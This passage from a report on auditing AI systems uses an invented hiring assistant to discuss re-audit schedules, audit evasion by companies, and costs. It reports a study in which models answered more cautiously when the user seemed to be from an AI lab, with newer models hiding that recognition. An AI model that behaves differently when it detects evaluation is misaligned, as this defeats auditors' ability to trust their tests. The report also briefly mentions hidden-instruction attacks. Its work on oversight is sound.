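Different parts can also be re-audited at different intervals. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about governance stay valid longest and findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest. Checking the employer's procedures once a year may be enough, while a memory that gains 50 comments a month may need checking every quarter.

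### How companies could avoid the rules

A company can stay below a threshold by splitting a large change into small ones. Ten patches might each count as "no effect" in R-BED but together amount to a different system. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and advises organisations to set a limit on accumulated change.

The best remedy is to measure changes from the last audited version instead of the previous one. The comparison should cover the whole system, so that a company can't spread one large change across the prompt, the filters and retrieval. But providers withdraw old models, sometimes within a year of an audit, so the auditor should store the audited version's answer to every test input. The stored answers can still be used after the model is withdrawn, but nobody can test it on new inputs.

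A company can also tune its system to pass tests it knows, perhaps without meaning to cheat, by fixing only the faults those tests reveal. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders some that the provider never sees. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep auditors' test material or train on it. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model's training data included the tests.

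Replacing tests makes results harder to compare over time. The employer could keep 100 of its 200 pairs for comparison and let the auditor replace the other 100 each year. But using only 100 fixed pairs raises the standard error from 0.085 to 0.12 points, which makes small changes harder to detect.

Secret tests are less useful if the model can tell who is asking. Krywko reports that in August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones did not.

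Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random interactions doesn't help people anticipate new problems. An auditor of the hiring assistant could combine the two ideas by designing test applications for a suspected problem and submitting them through the employer's ordinary website. The employer would have to remove them afterwards so they don't reach a shortlist or attract comments that end up in the memory.

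Companies can also prepare for an audit whose date they know. The theory of random inspections suggests that an unpredictable date makes this harder. Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections only in their highest level of assurance, which they consider infeasible today. An easier check is for the auditor to pick a few ordinary days at random and use the log of component changes to compare their prompts, filters and routing with those on the day of the audit. An employer that had switched on a strict filter the day before the audit would also have to falsify the log to hide this.

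There may not be enough auditors to carry out any of these rules. Chiodo tells Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model release about every 110 days. A developer that released models at this pace would need more than three audits a year, and an audit that took several months could easily run into the next release.

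Partial re-audits reduce the work, but only if the first auditor recorded which claims depend on which parts. Letting operators run the fixed tests saves more effort but relies on their honesty, so auditors should repeat a sample of those tests. If there is still too much to do, Srivastava would start with the most serious risks and reserve some capacity for random audits. The operator would then list whatever nobody has examined, instead of quietly reclassifying it as low-risk.

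### One year of the hiring assistant

In this invented year, the employer receives 5,000 applications. An auditor reports on 15 January that the scores don't depend on names and that the assistant resists known ways of hiding instructions. Then six things happen:

- On 10 March, the provider points the alias at a newer model, which gives applicants with foreign names 0.4 points less on average.
- On 12 May, the employer rewrites the prompt to make the assistant sound like a tough recruiter. All scores fall slightly, but the gap between names doesn't grow.
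- On 1 July, the provider adds a filter against terrorist content without announcing it. The filter blocks about one application in 100, because the applicant shares a name with a known terrorist. These applicants get no score. The provider corrects the filter on 20 November.
- By 1 August, the recruiters' stored comments have led the assistant to deduct a point for career gaps.
- On 7 September, a manager starts using the assistant to rank 40 employees for promotion. The software asks for a vacancy number, so the manager invents one.
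- On 12 October, a researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions, and it works on the assistant.

The trigger policy follows the table of responses and includes the weekly test with 200 pairs. Under the yearly policy, the auditor returns the following 15 January. The combined policy does both.

| Event | Triggers alone | Yearly audit alone | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, March | Found within about a week | Found in January | Found within about a week |
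| Prompt edit, May | Tested before release, no harm found | Examined in January, no harm found | Tested before release, no harm found |
| New filter, July | Found within about a week | Probably never found | Found within about a week |
| Effect of memory, August | Not found | Found in January with new tests | Found in January with new tests |
| Ranking staff, September | Not found | Probably found in January | Probably found in January |
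| New attack, October | Found within about a week | Found in January | Found within about a week |

In March, the weekly test shows the gap between names, and a second run rules out chance. The employer switches back to the dated snapshot of the old model, which returns the assistant to its audited state without another audit. By then, the new model has scored about 100 applications. Under the yearly policy, it would have scored about 4,300 before the next audit. The employer can use the January audit to examine the newer model before the provider retires the old one.

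The weekly test also exposes the filter, because several names in the test pairs get no score. This works only if the employer counts missing scores, since an average gap calculated only from complete pairs would look normal. Recruiters score the blocked applications by hand until November, and the auditor confirms that this treats applicants fairly. Under the yearly policy, about 19 applicants would go without a score, and a January test would find nothing wrong, so the auditor could discover the fault only by searching old records.

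The memory trigger does go off in August, when the number of stored comments passes its limit. The employer runs the 200 pairs with and without the memory and sees no difference, because the applications in each pair have the same career history. In January, the auditor reads some of the comments, adds pairs that differ in career gaps and finds the penalty. By then, the penalty has been in place for about 2,300 applications. A quarterly check of the memory with new tests would have found it in mid-October, after about 1,000.

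New uses are also supposed to trigger a re-audit, but the manager reports nothing. A random sample of 100 of the about 5,000 records has a 56% chance of including at least one of the 40 employees, and a sample of 300 has a 92% chance. The auditor would still have to notice that the vacancy number is false. Interviews with managers might be quicker.

In October, the employer adds the new attack to its tests, finds that the attack works and installs a step that strips hidden text from applications. Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence. The auditor therefore checks that the step stops the attack and doesn't delete genuine parts of an application.

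If the partial re-audits in July and October cost $15,000 each, the combined policy costs $80,000 in audit fees, compared with $50,000 for the yearly audit alone. The extra $30,000 lets the employer find, within about a week, three faults that would otherwise have lasted for months. Triggers alone cost only $30,000, but they leave two faults in place with no scheduled audit to find them. The result depends on which events occur. If the year's only faults had come from stored comments and unreported uses, these triggers would have found nothing.
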